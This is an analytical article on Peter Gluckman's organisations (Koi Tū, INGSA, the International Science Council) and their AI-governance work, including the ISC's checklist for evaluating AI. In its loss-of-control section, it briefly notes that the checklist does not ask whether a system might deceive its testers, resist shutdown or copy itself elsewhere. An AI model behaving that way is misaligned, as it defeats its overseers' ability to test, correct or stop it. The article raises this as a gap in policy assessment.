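# Koi Tū, Peter Gluckman and the International Science Council's work on AI governance

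## Peter Gluckman and the three organisations

Sir Peter Gluckman is a New Zealand medical scientist whose second career has been in science advice, which involves explaining research evidence and its uncertainties to people who make public policy. From 2009 to 2018 he was the first chief science adviser to a New Zealand prime minister. He was the founding chair of the International Network for Governmental Science Advice (INGSA), and he founded and still runs Koi Tū Centre for Informed Futures, an Auckland think tank. From October 2021 to October 2026 he was president of the International Science Council (ISC), a Paris-based body whose members are scientific unions, academies and research councils. People in all three organisations have worked on how governments should deal with AI. Gluckman led all three, often at the same time, so it is hard to tell which organisation did what, and readers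 can easily mistake his familiar name for a sign of influence.

None of the three organisations can make binding rules. They can bring people together, publish and advise, but any effect on policy depends on someone with authority using their work.

### Offices and dates

According to Koi Tū's *About* page, Gluckman finished his nine-year term as adviser convinced that long-term problems got too little attention, and in 2019 he and his team from the advisory office set up the centre. New Zealand's governor-general launched it on 4 March 2020. In *Speech at the official launch of Koi Tū*, Gluckman (2020) listed chair of INGSA among his roles, along with a new one, president-elect of the ISC.

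He took over the ISC the following year. Its members elected a new governing board on 14 October 2021, for what the ISC then described as a three-year period. Gluckman stayed for five years because the members changed the rules during his term. In March 2024 they lengthened board terms to four years and staggered them, so that half the board leaves every two years. The ISC's *Call for nominations ISC Governing Board 2024* (2024) mentions a special vote, concluded on the same day, on an extraordinary process for introducing the new cycle, which treated the sitting president separately.

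His successor is Robbert Dijkgraaf, a theoretical physicist who once directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and later served as the Netherlands' education minister. The ISC appointed him president-elect in January 2025, and he took over at a members' meeting in Beijing, after three days of public sessions whose themes included responsible AI. *2026国际科学理事会中期会员大会暨北京科学对话在京开幕* (高 and 金, 2026) dates the members' meeting to 22–23 October 2026. *Robbert Dijkgraaf is het nieuwe gezicht van de internationale wetenschap* (Linthorst, 2026) draws on a telephone call with Dijkgraaf on the Friday evening, when he had just begun his four-year term.

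### The International Science Council

The International Council for Science (ICSU), a federation founded in 1931, merged with the International Social Science Council in 2018 to form the ISC. The ISC is an association under French law with more than 250 member organisations; Linthorst counts 266. It calls itself non-governmental, which is accurate for its legal form, but its members include a few government ministries, such as Spain's and Oman's.

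The International Science Council's *Statutes and Rules of Procedure* (2025) give international disciplinary unions 40 percent of the vote in the General Assembly, national academies and research councils another 40 percent, and a mixed group of other scientific organisations the remaining 20 percent. In votes on money, a member's weight depends on its position in the scale of dues. The assembly meets every four years and elects the governing board, whose members sit in a personal capacity and not as delegates of their institutions. As president, Gluckman chaired the board and the assembly. The chief executive, Salvatore Aricò at the time of the handover, runs the secretariat.

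The clearest example of what this structure can do in practice is unrelated to AI. The ISC and the UN's disaster risk office maintain a set of standard definitions of hazards, and more than 200 experts contributed to the 2025 revision. According to the International Science Council's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the UN office now uses these definitions to classify hazards in its system for tracking disaster losses, and they are also used in a statistical framework that the UN Statistical Commission approved in March 2026. This is documented uptake, since a named body with its own authority is using a named text. Most of the ISC's activity leaves less evidence of uptake. For example, its leaders held around 25 meetings with diplomats and UN officials in New York in 2025, which strengthened relationships, according to the report. They may have done so, but the meetings themselves show only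 that the ISC had access.

Press coverage can blur this distinction. In *国际科学理事会中期会员大会聚焦以科技应对全球挑战*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 温 (2026) wrote that the ISC's assessments and advice directly influence policy and rule-making at the UN and worldwide. This is partly true of the hazard definitions, but as a general description it goes well beyond any power the statutes confer.

Members' dues supply most of the ISC's money. For 2025 the International Science Council also acknowledged support from seven other sources:

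- the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST)
- New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment
- the United States' National Science Foundation
- Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC)
- the Frontiers Research Foundation
- a disaster-research centre in Taipei
- the University of Bergen

Two of these funders bear most on independence. The New Zealand ministry belongs to the government that Gluckman served until 2018, and it supported the ISC while he was ISC president. CAST, an umbrella body for Chinese scientific societies, is both a funder and a voting member of the ISC, and it co-organised the Beijing meeting. 高 and 金 report that CAST's president is a vice-chairman of China's national political advisory conference. However, the ISC has more than one patron, including an American federal agency, and nothing in the list shows that any funder shaped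 an ISC text on AI. The list doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell how much the ISC would lose if a funder left. In 2025, the ISC published a position calling for clear disclosure of who funds research.

The ISC has set up a charitable foundation in the UK to raise money beyond the dues, according to the International Science Council's *ISC Foundation* page. Its statutes also allow the ISC to compensate the institutions of its president and other officers for part of the time those officers spend on its business, if two thirds of the members voting agree. This provision is not evidence that Koi Tū or the University of Auckland received anything.

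### INGSA and its ties to the ISC

INGSA grew out of a 2014 conference in Auckland. In 2012 two scholars of science policy, Doubleday and Wilsdon, published a commentary in *Nature* that caught the attention of Steven Wilson, then executive director of ICSU. Wilson asked Gluckman to chair a working group and organise the conference alongside ICSU's congress. INGSA's *Our Story* puts attendance at over 220 delegates from more than 40 countries. The delegates called for a permanent network, which became INGSA. Canada's IDRC and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, funded its early years. Regional chapters opened in Africa in 2016 and in Asia and Latin America in 2017. In 2022 the network changed "Government" in its name to "Governmental" to include local and international levels and the non-governmental bodies that advise them.

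INGSA now claims more than 6,500 members in over 160 countries, but most have little say in how it is run. Under the *Rules of International Network for Governmental Science Advice Incorporated* (2026), anyone who signs up to the network becomes an associate member, who can vote only in the election of officers. Full members, who can vote on changes to the rules, are the people already sitting on the governing board and the chapter committees. The society is registered in New Zealand. Rémi Quirion has succeeded Gluckman as president. Quirion, then Quebec's chief scientist, signed his office's February 2026 report (Scientifique en chef du Québec, 2026) as president of INGSA.

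INGSA is formally an affiliated body of the ISC, a status the ISC's board gives to groups that it sponsors or coordinates, or that provide services on its behalf. INGSA describes itself as an independent affiliate. It has no vote in the ISC, but the ISC's chief executive, or a nominee, sits on INGSA's governing board by right, and one of INGSA's stated objects is to assist the ISC. The strongest provision covers in-depth thematic reports and substantive dealings with international agencies. INGSA's board approves such work, but the ISC's chief executive and INGSA's executive director must then agree on how to carry it out. If they cannot agree, the ISC's board reviews the matter. Much of the international work INGSA might do on AI would fall under that rule. At least on paper, therefore, the two bodies are not independent voices when they appear at the same forum.

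INGSA's financial arrangements are less clear. In a guide for INGSA's 2024 conference in Kigali, the International Science Council (2024) described itself as a trustee of INGSA's funds and said it approved INGSA's strategy, activity plans and budgets. Under the 2026 rules, INGSA can pass surplus funds to the trustees of an INGSA Trust, which dates from December 2020, and call the money back when it needs it. The trustees also set up the committee that nominates board members, and must consent to any change in the rules. But the rules do not name the trustees, and they provide only for the ISC to review INGSA's activities from time to time, with no mention of it approving budgets. The affiliation and the board seat still stood in 2026, but it is unclear whether the ISC was still a trustee.

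### Koi Tū and the secretariat

Koi Tū is the smallest of the three organisations and the only one without members. It started inside the University of Auckland's Faculty of Arts, and the university underwrote its start-up phase. On 1 April 2025 it became an independent charitable trust. Gluckman is managing trustee, and a board led by the businesswoman Bridget Coates oversees strategy. When Koi Tū announced its independence, it said it would stay in its premises and continue to collaborate with the university on research.

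Koi Tū is funded mainly by philanthropy. Gluckman, its founder, said at the launch that the centre would rely on donors "to avoid capture", and its supporters include family foundations, several wealthy individuals and his own family. It also takes government and industry contracts when it judges that they do not compromise its independence. Donations can free a think tank from the influence of a ministry or vice-chancellor, but not from that of its donors.

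For some years Koi Tū also housed INGSA's secretariat. The University of Auckland's *Sir Peter Gluckman leads think tank focused on critical global issues* mentions this in March 2020, and an older version of INGSA's contact page lists Koi Tū as host. The newer version names only the university, with the same programme officer as the contact, and INGSA's *Governance* page also places the secretariat at the university. Neither version of the contact page is dated, so it is unclear whether the change came with Koi Tū's independence. The formal link between Koi Tū and INGSA appears to have lapsed, though the people probably remain close by.

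Koi Tū and the ISC had no comparable arrangement. Koi Tū is not on the ISC's 2025 membership list, where the Royal Society Te Apārangi represents New Zealand. The link between them was Gluckman, who led both for five years.

### Science advice as brokerage

Gluckman calls the adviser's role brokerage. The adviser sets out what the evidence supports, how uncertain it is and what options are open. Elected governments then weigh the values at stake and decide. If a minister asked whether to ban phones in schools, a broker would report what studies have found about attention and bullying, how far those findings can be trusted, and what a full ban, a partial ban or no ban would probably do. The minister, who answers to voters, would then decide how to weigh better concentration against parents' wish to reach their children.

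The language of brokerage recurs across Gluckman's organisations. Koi Tū's staff describe themselves as "brokers and conduits", and in the foreword to the ISC's 2025 report Gluckman and Aricò wrote that the council had needed to invest in "science brokerage at the multilateral level". Gluckman explained his reasoning in the 2020 speech. He said that in his public roles he had seen complex issues produce an "inevitable collision" of knowledge and expertise with contested values, and he complained that trade-offs get little honest attention in public decision-making. If the hard part of a decision is a trade-off between things people value, more evidence will not settle it, and an adviser who claims that it will takes the choice away from the people entitled to make it.

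The main objection is that values shape the advice long before the minister sees any options. Somebody has to decide which question to ask. In the phone example, a review of exam results and a review of loneliness could support different policies, and the choice between them is not a scientific one. Somebody also has to decide how much evidence is enough to report a harm, which depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger would be worse. Whoever then draws up the list of options rules some out before the minister can consider them. On this view, the broker has made part of the decision without a mandate, and perhaps without noticing.

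Gluckman did not address this objection in the speech, but part of what he said helps to answer it. He said that academics could no longer study such issues from inside their "encapsulated ivory towers", and he wanted communities, businesses and civil society to work on them as partners. If more kinds of people help to frame the question, no single profession's values determine it unnoticed, though somebody still has to choose the partners. The 2025 foreword is harder to reconcile with the objection. In it, Gluckman and Aricò distinguished firmly between scientific information and unverified opinion, and wrote that science can offer "an objective view of our shared world". That distinction may hold for a measured quantity, but it is much harder to maintain for the choice of what to measure.

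Brokerage therefore seems sounder as a rule about who should decide than as a claim that the adviser is neutral. This matters for the ISC's later checklist for evaluating AI, because every question chosen for governments to ask helps frame the issue.

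## The 2018 report on wellbeing and digital technology

In April 2016 an advisory group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of wealthy democracies, met to discuss the digital economy and society. Gluckman, then still New Zealand's chief science adviser, contributed a commentary. Gluckman (2018) recounts in *The Digital Economy and Society* that the discussion showed how little analysis existed of the social effects of digital technology, and that the meeting helped to start an OECD programme called Going Digital. The OECD's science, technology and innovation directorate later asked INGSA, which Gluckman chaired, to examine how digitalisation affects human wellbeing.

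His article, which appeared in the New Zealand journal *Policy Quarterly* in February 2018, is a slightly expanded version of the commentary. His main complaint was that companies release digital products and people adopt them for convenience, with hardly any debate beforehand about whether the change is desirable. He argued that when governments have restricted a technology in advance, they have generally done so to protect existing firms from losses, even if they gave other reasons. He then discussed the effects on states, communities, schools and individuals. For example, digital connections make it easier for multinational companies to minimise tax, which reduces the revenue that funds a country's social safety net, while automation may leave more people in need of one. On AI, he asked who is accountable when an automated decision causes unintended harm, and how relying on such systems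 might affect people's sense of autonomy. Gluckman accurately described the article as a prompt for discussion rather than rigorous research. For instance, he wrote that data suggest new technologies may shorten pupils' attention spans, but he cited none.

This work predates Koi Tū, which opened in March 2020. Gluckman wrote the INGSA report, *Understanding wellbeing in the context of rapid digital and associated transformations* (Gluckman and Allen, 2018), with Kristiann Allen, the network's secretary. They listed their affiliations as INGSA, the prime minister's science advisory office (until July 2018) and the University of Auckland, including its Centre for Science in Policy, Diplomacy and Society (SciPoDS). SciPoDS's *From global to local* describes the centre as a think tank within the university's Public Policy Institute. When Gluckman presented the report at the OECD in October 2018,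 he signed his slides, *Standards of evidence in policy advice* (Gluckman, 2018), as chair of INGSA and a member of SciPoDS. Koi Tū's website has a page for the report, also titled *Understanding wellbeing in the context of rapid digital and associated transformations*, but it credits INGSA.

### What existing measures missed

The OECD already had a framework for comparing wellbeing between countries. According to *Understanding how the digital transformation affects people's well-being*, a chapter of the OECD's 2019 report *How's Life in the Digital Age?*, it covers 11 dimensions of people's lives, including income, housing, health, social connections and how satisfied people say they are. Gluckman and Allen thought the framework was not sensitive enough to pick up much of what digital technology changes.

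They argued in part that statistics agencies count what is easy to count. Voter turnout can hold steady while personalised messages change how voters make up their minds. A time-use survey can record an hour spent with friends online without showing whether it made anyone less lonely.

Gluckman and Allen also argued that digital technology may change what people regard as wellbeing. An employment rate is harder to interpret if people move constantly between short contracts, and a figure for educational attainment misses what they teach themselves online. Privacy and autonomy are social constructs dating largely from the Enlightenment, and Gluckman and Allen thought they could change quickly, even though citizens of liberal democracies tend to treat them as constants. This is more troubling than the problem of counting, because even with a better survey, a statistician would have to decide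 whether people who stopped caring about privacy had lost something or just changed their minds.

### From concept paper to report

Gluckman and Allen began with a concept paper that contained a draft of their analytical tables. They sent it to senior and early-career researchers and policymakers in INGSA's network. The New Zealand Treasury, which had its own framework for making policy around living standards, also commented. Gluckman and Allen then revised the tables and took them to an expert workshop in London in April 2018.

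OECD staff opened the workshop by presenting on Going Digital and on how statisticians derive indicators. Participants then worked through the tables in small groups. Gluckman and Allen asked them to propose indicators where they could, and otherwise to identify gaps in policy or knowledge. INGSA released the final report in September 2018, according to its *Human Wellbeing in the Digital Age Workshop* (2018). In their acknowledgements, Gluckman and Allen named the Wellcome Trust as funder and thanked the OECD for its expertise and for championing the project.

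The 25 listed participants include the two authors and three OECD officials. They represent a good range of fields, from anthropology to data science, but all worked for the OECD or for institutions in Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia or New Zealand. INGSA already had chapters in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### The analytical instrument

The instrument starts from human institutions and is used to examine how technology is changing them. Gluckman and Allen used "institution" in the broad sense associated with Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. This sense covers unwritten norms as well as formal laws. A court is an institution, and so is the way parents in a society usually bring up their children.

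The report's appendix sorts 20 institutions into three tables. Institutions of the self include privacy and measures of self-worth, those of social life include friendship and family, and those of civic life include the news media and the rule of law. Each row describes what the institution is changing from and towards, followed by the potential opportunities, unintended consequences and inequities.

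The row on human development deals largely with early childhood learning. It describes a shift away from young children learning by experience and by imitating their families and carers, with some formal instruction, and building social skills through physical play. Instead, they learn on devices and play less with other children. The opportunity is a wider range of learning, especially for isolated or disadvantaged communities that lack good schools. The possible harms include weaker social skills, shorter attention, less self-control under stress and changes in personality. Gluckman and Allen said that the technology was changing quickly and well-designed research was scarce, so educators were relying largely on intuition and bias. They did not say whether the gains outweigh the harms.

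The user of the instrument is supposed to repeat the exercise for four kinds of technology:

- monitoring and information technologies, such as sensors
- automation, such as robotics
- AI and related technologies
- communication technologies, including social media

Gluckman and Allen warned against treating digitalisation as a single thing. A parent, for example, would have different worries about a nursery camera, a robot toy, an AI tutor and a video call with a grandparent. Yet the report's tables have no columns for the four types, and the row on human development refers mostly to devices in general. Some cells do mention AI. In the row on the rule of law, for example, Gluckman and Allen ask what kind of accountability could apply to a robot or an algorithm. But the tables don't show how AI's effects differ from those of social media, which limits their use for governing AI in particular.

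### Five neglected areas

Gluckman and Allen used the workshop to identify five areas that they thought digital technology was likely to affect strongly and that existing indices neglected. They suggested monitoring, policy and research for each area, and the table lists some of these suggestions.

| Area | Monitoring | Policy | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human development | Self-control, resilience and empathy after early childhood education | Ethical standards for children's use of technology | Basic skills that children need at each age |
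| Mental health | Loneliness, face-to-face contact, media use, suicide rates by age | Youth strategies that cover life online | Causes of mental illness at different ages, such as cyberbullying or insecure gig work |
| Social inclusion | Better links between social and demographic data | Protection from unfair algorithmic decisions on immigration, justice and credit | How groups form online, and who benefits from the internet |
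| Personal and public security | Security incidents with a link to online activity | Specialised police training, and a review of how laws apply online | Online forums that incite violence or hatred |
| Governance | Rules on data, and a register of organisations that hold private data | Digital literacy, and the ability to guide platform companies | Effects of fake news and persuasive technology on decisions |

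Some of these proposals were much closer to being usable than others. A statistics office could easily add a question about loneliness to a national survey. But Gluckman and Allen conceded that researchers probably did not yet know enough about social inclusion to set policy or even decide what to monitor.

Some of the monitoring proposals would measure a government's efforts rather than people's wellbeing. Examples are whether a country has rules on data and whether it trains journalists to write long analytical pieces. The OECD framework deliberately measures outcomes and leaves out such inputs, so a good part of the governance row would have fitted it badly.

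### Limits and the authors' replies

Gluckman and Allen chose the areas using their own judgement and that of the people they invited. They described no vote or scoring method, and a different group might have chosen differently. They acknowledged that for some elements it is hard to show that a digital change caused a change in wellbeing, but argued that the effects are so pervasive that researchers should not limit themselves to existing measures and methods. That is a good reason to begin research, but it does not support any particular claim about harm. For example, the abstract refers to evidence that rapid change may overtax the human brain, which evolved for smaller social networks, but the body of the report cites no study of this.

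The problem matters most for mental health. Gluckman and Allen wrote that many of the pressures behind the growing burden of mental illness seemed to be related, directly or indirectly, to digitalisation. A year later the OECD noted that teenage depression had risen as smartphones spread, but it found no strong evidence that one caused the other, since other things were changing too. The OECD's *Who uses digital technology, why they use it and how it shapes well-being* (2025) draws on a poll in which people who spent more than two hours a day on screens tended to report lower wellbeing, but lack of sleep, financial hardship and low physical activity were the strongest predictors. A single poll cannot establish causes either, and the OECD called for data collected over time. Gluckman and Allen were right to want more monitoring, but this evidence does not prove their diagnosis.

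The report is also limited by its starting point in liberal democracies. Burr and Floridi (2020), citing the philosopher Anna Alexandrova, note in *The Ethics of Digital Well-Being* that any measure of wellbeing assumes something about what is good for people. Gluckman and Allen took individual autonomy, privacy and representative government as their baseline, and they labelled one row "Societal values (western)". They acknowledged that people in different cultures understand the self and privacy differently, and wrote that their findings needed testing across cultures and that a separate study of values should accompany the work. But they also called the institutions in their tables more or less universal, and the workshop was poorly suited to checking this.

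Gluckman and Allen acknowledged that the from-and-towards format reflects the viewpoint of people who adopted digital technology after growing up without it. People who grew up with it may not share their worries. Gluckman and Allen said they chose this perspective deliberately, because it makes change visible and opens a debate about which uses of technology are desirable. They also recommended separate indicators for different age groups.

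This reply works only if the description of the past is accurate, and some of the "from" entries look rosy. In them, teachers are authoritative and respected, people form opinions from a diverse diet of news, and everyone recognises the authority of parents, so almost any change looks like a loss. The OECD's *How do people experience new technologies and generative AI?* (2025) reports on the same poll of 14,611 people in 14 countries. Adults aged 18 to 45 were the most likely to say that technology had strengthened their closest relationships, while most people over 55 did not think so. Younger people also reported more negative experiences, so the poll does not show that the older generation's worries are misplaced.

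### Who used the report

The OECD cited the report but did not adopt its instrument. The 2019 chapter, part of one of almost 100 Going Digital outputs, summarised Gluckman and Allen's three groups of institutions and five areas in a box on alternative approaches. The OECD kept its own 11 dimensions, under which it identified 39 key impacts and selected 33 indicators. These include cyberbullying, disinformation and extreme internet use among children, which overlap with Gluckman and Allen's concerns, but the OECD attributed its list of impacts to a review of the wider literature.

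The gap in measurement persisted. A later OECD policy note, *Measuring well-being in the digital age*, described national efforts as piecemeal and called for a standard set of wellbeing questions in surveys of technology use. The OECD's 2025 poll partly filled the gap. Zarnic (2025), the OECD official in charge of this work, said in the presentation *New data for measuring the impact of new technologies on people's well-being* that the poll focused on the least understood effects, such as those on social connectedness, mental health, civic space and perceived security. These resemble four of the five areas in the 2018 report. But Zarnic based the work on the OECD's own framework, and several groups could easily have arrived at the same concerns independently. The resemblance suggests that Gluckman and Allen chose sensible subjects, but it is weak evidence that they influenced the poll.

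Burr and Floridi quoted a sentence from the report in the opening pages of their edited collection on digital wellbeing. They used it to illustrate an interest in the subject that went beyond the psychological and social effects of particular technologies. The quotation shows that specialists had noticed the report, but not that anyone had tested the instrument. The International Science Council, with Gluckman as president, made more practical use of the report by drawing on it for part of *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies* (2023).

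## The ISC's checklist for evaluating AI, 2023–2024

The ISC framework is a list of questions for anyone deciding whether to allow, regulate or use a new technology. The ISC published it as a discussion paper in October 2023 and as a revised guide in April 2024. Gluckman drafted both editions with Hema Sridhar, a former chief science adviser to New Zealand's Ministry of Defence who had become a research fellow at the University of Auckland and Koi Tū's strategic adviser on technology.

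### Why the ISC chose a checklist

In March 2023 the Hindustan Times published *G20 must set up an international panel on technological change*, in which the scientists Rees, Sondhi and VijayRaghavan (2023) proposed that India use its year as host of the G20, a group of large economies, to start an international study of rapid technological change. Martin Rees is a former president of the Royal Society and co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, and K VijayRaghavan had been the Indian government's principal scientific adviser. The ISC later cited their article and thanked all three for their advice.

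At the guide's launch in April 2024, Gluckman said in *Speech at the launch of international technology framework* that leading scientists, whom he did not name, had made a similar request 18 months earlier, asking whether the ISC would become an independent assessor of AI technologies. Taken literally, that timing puts the request before the G20 article, so it is unclear whether the two are connected.

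An assessment body would have reviewed the evidence on AI and published findings. Gluckman found the idea "superficially appealing", but after discussions in New York, Geneva, Paris and Brussels he and his colleagues judged it impractical. He did not explain why, though such a body would presumably need steady funding and some access to companies' systems. He thought high-level principles were easy to write but had little effect, and that general talk of regulation was almost meaningless when a technology moves so fast. In his view, somebody first had to work out what there was to regulate, and why. The ISC instead offered a list of things for others to consider when making their own assessments.

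The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, thought the ISC might be able to take on the larger role. In August 2024 it named the ISC as one of three plausible but imperfect hosts for a report on the risks of advanced AI, and noted that the ISC carried less geopolitical baggage. The UN set up its own scientific panel a year later. *Dealing with the tsunami of AI and other new tech* (2026), written for the Hindustan Times by the same writers as the G20 article, calls on national governments to have senior science and technology advisers who would analyse and forecast transformative technologies.

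### Two launches

According to Koi Tū's *Call for framework to evaluate new AI tech*, the ISC released the first edition a week before the UK's AI Safety Summit and asked for comments. The second came out in Paris on 22 April 2024, the evening before a two-day OECD ministerial meeting on science and technology. It was to be shared at a ministers' working lunch on AI, according to the ISC's *Unlocking the Future* (2024). There is no account of how the ministers responded.

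News coverage was unclear about whose work this was. RNZ's *'Good and bad purposes' of new tech examined in new report* (2024) credited Koi Tū. The International Science Council's *A guide for policy-makers* (2024) lists Sridhar under the University of Auckland and does not mention Koi Tū. The fairest description is that two people from Koi Tū, one of whom led the ISC, wrote the document for the ISC.

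### Structure and sources

The framework has five broad categories: wellbeing, the economy, the environment, geopolitics and the technology itself. The first covers individuals, social life and civic life, and the last covers a system's data, model, and task and output. Each criterion comes with one or more questions. In the 2024 edition, the International Science Council colour-coded each criterion by source, which gives these totals:

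| Group | Example of a question | OECD | 2018 wellbeing report | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Can users opt out, or challenge the output? | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Social life | Does the system affect meaningful human contact? | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Civic life | Can people still tell whom to hold accountable? | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Economy | Would a disruption affect essential services? | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
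| Geopolitics | Could states or companies use it to spread disinformation? | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Environment | Where does its energy come from? | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Data and input | Is the dataset representative? | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Model | Does the model change through use? | 11 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Task and output | How autonomous are its actions? | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 38 | 17 | 19 | 74 |

Just over half the criteria come from the OECD's (2022) scheme for classifying AI systems. According to the *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, the organisation's network of AI experts developed the scheme to help policymakers assess the opportunities and risks of different types of system. The ISC took all 37 criteria in the OECD's summary, merging two about business use, and often kept the wording. It also credited the OECD with criteria on the manipulation of people's identity or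 values and on the degree of human involvement, neither of which has its own entry in that summary.

Because the checklist borrows so much from a classification scheme, many of its technical questions describe a system without evaluating it. An official can establish that a model is statistical, that it consists of several linked models and that its developer trained it centrally, and not know whether to allow it. Such facts are still useful preparation. For example, a model that keeps changing after release needs repeated checks.

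Most of the questions about people came from the 2018 report. The ISC reused 16 of the 20 institutions in Gluckman and Allen's tables and added mental health, one of their five neglected areas. It left out self-sufficiency, friendship, romantic partnership and family, though a general question about human contact and emotional relationships partly covers the last three.

The ISC based several of its questions on the unintended consequences in the tables and left out the opportunities. On self-worth, for example, it asked about pressure to present an idealised self and to compete with machines. Gluckman and Allen had also seen a possible benefit, that isolated or marginalised people might find a wider range of images of people like themselves. However, the ISC improved the row on western societal values by asking whether a system breaches the values of the culture that uses it.

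### What changed in 2024

The first edition had 66 criteria. The second added ten and dropped two. Four additions widened the framework considerably:

- **Indigenous knowledge:** whether a system could corrupt or misappropriate it, and whether protections are adequate
- **The scientific system:** effects on research integrity and on trust in science
- **Dual use:** whether a technology has military as well as civilian applications
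- **The AI divide:** whether a system worsens existing digital inequalities or creates new ones

The other six cover self-expression, human-machine interaction, interoperability, social licence (the public's continuing acceptance of a use), the fragmentation of the global order, and energy sources.

The ISC removed a criterion on trade agreements and one called "Equity", which covered whether a technology would reduce or increase inequalities of any kind. The question on the AI divide is a poor replacement, because it covers only digital inequalities and only harm. The second edition also dropped the first edition's wording on the direction in which a system might affect human rights and wellbeing. These changes made the checklist less suited to weighing benefits against risks, which it is meant to do.

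### From the list to a decision

The ISC proposed seven uses for the 2024 guide, which it also issued as an editable spreadsheet:

- turning principles into policy, for example in a national AI strategy
- informing impact assessments, such as those under the European Union's AI Act
- scanning for future risks
- testing ethical principles against the full range of impacts
- taking stock of existing rules and finding gaps
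- guiding a government's own use of AI
- supporting public debate about acceptable uses

The ISC gave no worked example, so here is an invented one. A welfare ministry has records on 10,000 families, 200 of whom need help. Its model has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the families who need help, and 90% specificity, meaning it leaves 90% of the others unflagged. It flags 180 of the 200 families in need and misses 20. It also flags 980 of the other 9,800. Of the 1,160 flagged families, only 180, or 15.5%, need help.

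The framework would make officials ask many questions they might otherwise skip, such as whether the records represent all kinds of families, whether a family can opt out or contest a flag, whether a caseworker can overrule the model, and who is responsible for a mistake. Under "Evaluation", they would ask whether standards or methods exist for judging the output. Such methods do exist, including the arithmetic above, but the framework doesn't indicate whether 15.5% is good enough.

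That depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a friendly phone call offering support, 980 unnecessary calls may be acceptable in order to reach 180 families. If it leads to an investigation of the parents, 980 unnecessary investigations could be intolerable. If the ministry made the model stricter, with 99% specificity but only 60% sensitivity, the model would flag 218 families, 120 of them (55%) in need, and miss 80 others in need. It would wrongly flag fewer families but miss more of those in need. On Gluckman's own view of science advice, the choice between the two settings belongs to elected politicians. The ISC suggested that governments could use the framework to define "appropriate risk thresholds" for their own AI, but it offered no method for doing so.

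Gluckman has since argued that agencies should not make such judgements unchecked. *Moving in parallel* (Lala, Erwin and Gluckman, 2026), a Koi Tū commentary on the New Zealand government's use of data and AI, noted that people cannot meaningfully opt out of providing much of their data when they need healthcare, schooling or income support. A person might be refused assistance without learning how an algorithm shaped the decision. New Zealand already has a charter for government algorithms and a toolkit for assessing their impact, among other guidance, but Lala and colleagues cited a review of the charter's first year, which found that agencies largely had to interpret their commitments themselves. They called a system of "self-design, self-assessment and self-auditing" indefensible if the government wants to keep its social licence.

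They proposed an independent body with a statutory mandate to review high-impact uses, check agencies' impact assessments, keep a public register and publish its findings. It could recommend, but not order, that an agency correct, pause or stop a harmful use. In the welfare example, such a body could ask why the ministry had accepted 980 false flags. The proposal is compatible with the ISC framework, since an outside reviewer could work from the same list. But a ministry that fills in the spreadsheet for its own model is doing the kind of self-assessment that the commentary criticises.

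### No weights and no cases

In the launch speech, Gluckman compared the framework to a pilot's checklist, which the pilot must go through even when nothing seems wrong. The comparison supports making the framework broad, but is less apt in other respects. A pilot usually knows the right reading and must not take off without it, whereas the ISC framework has no correct answers and is voluntary.

It has no ranking, weights or scores either. The ISC wrote that no single consideration should take priority and that users should examine them all, even if they can quickly set some aside as irrelevant. This is defensible, because a school system choosing a tutoring program and a navy choosing a surveillance tool should not give privacy or energy use the same weight, and a committee in Paris is badly placed to set those weights for them. Adding up scores would also mislead, since disinformation comes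 up under several headings and would be counted more than once. Still, an official with 74 answers and no guidance on combining them can justify almost any decision.

People who commented on the first edition suggested testing the framework on case studies. The ISC declined, writing that this would be a significant undertaking and might narrow people's idea of how to use the framework, and that policymakers and local experts were better placed to do it. The worry about narrowing seems overdone, as three or four very different cases would have shown the framework's range. They could also have tested whether two teams assessing the same system reach similar answers. The ISC's announcement called the list "a validated taxonomy", but neither edition reports a validation study.

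The drafters toned down one of their claims. In 2023 Sridhar said that the framework brought "a layer of objectiveness" to a subjective area. By the guide's launch, the wording in Koi Tū's *NZ researchers drive work on international AI framework* was "a layer of structure", which is easier to defend. Sridhar had also suggested repeating an assessment after a year or two to see which risks had materialised. That is probably the best argument for an adaptable list, but somebody has to keep the list current. In 2023 the ISC committed to "produce and maintain" the framework, but in the 2024 edition it committed only to produce it.

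Gluckman said the framework would suit other technologies, such as synthetic biology, with minor amendments. But according to a footnote in the guide, the technological criteria, which make up 27 of the 74, are specific to AI and would need revision.

### Advanced AI and loss of control

The ISC acknowledged in both editions that some harms from AI could be "existential in magnitude", but little in the checklist reflects this. The list covers a system's autonomy, human oversight, whether anyone can predict jumps in capability, and whether artificial general intelligence could change the course of human evolution, but not whether a system might deceive its testers, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. In the first edition, the ISC asked whether methods existed to deal with "unforeseen emergent properties", but it cut that phrase in 2024.

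This was probably because Gluckman was mainly worried about other things. In Koi Tū's 2023 announcement, he said that a negative use of technology once meant a weapon that kills people, but now included effects on society and mental health. Koi Tū reused the quotation in 2024 with democracy added. A lack of expert advice doesn't explain it, since the people thanked in both editions include Rees, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed the Cambridge centre, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

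*AI 'as dangerous as a nuclear bomb', says Peter Gluckman*, Dunkley's undated interview for the New Zealand business site BusinessDesk, opens with Gluckman's warning that news publishers may struggle to make AI companies pay for their content. A caption adds that he sees issues of democracy and national security, as well as opportunities. The headline alone is poor evidence that he equates AI with nuclear weapons, and in his statements about the framework he rejected talk of technology destroying the world as simplistic.

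The omission matters a great deal when a government is deciding whether a company may release its most capable system, which the ISC also meant the framework to cover. It makes little difference to most decisions a ministry faces, such as the one about the welfare model above.

### Independence from government

In 2023 the ISC wrote that such a framework should ideally be independent of government and industry claims. In 2024 it wrote that it had developed this one independently of both. The claim of independence from industry is the better supported, because the guide thanks 17 people by name and lists none of them under a company.

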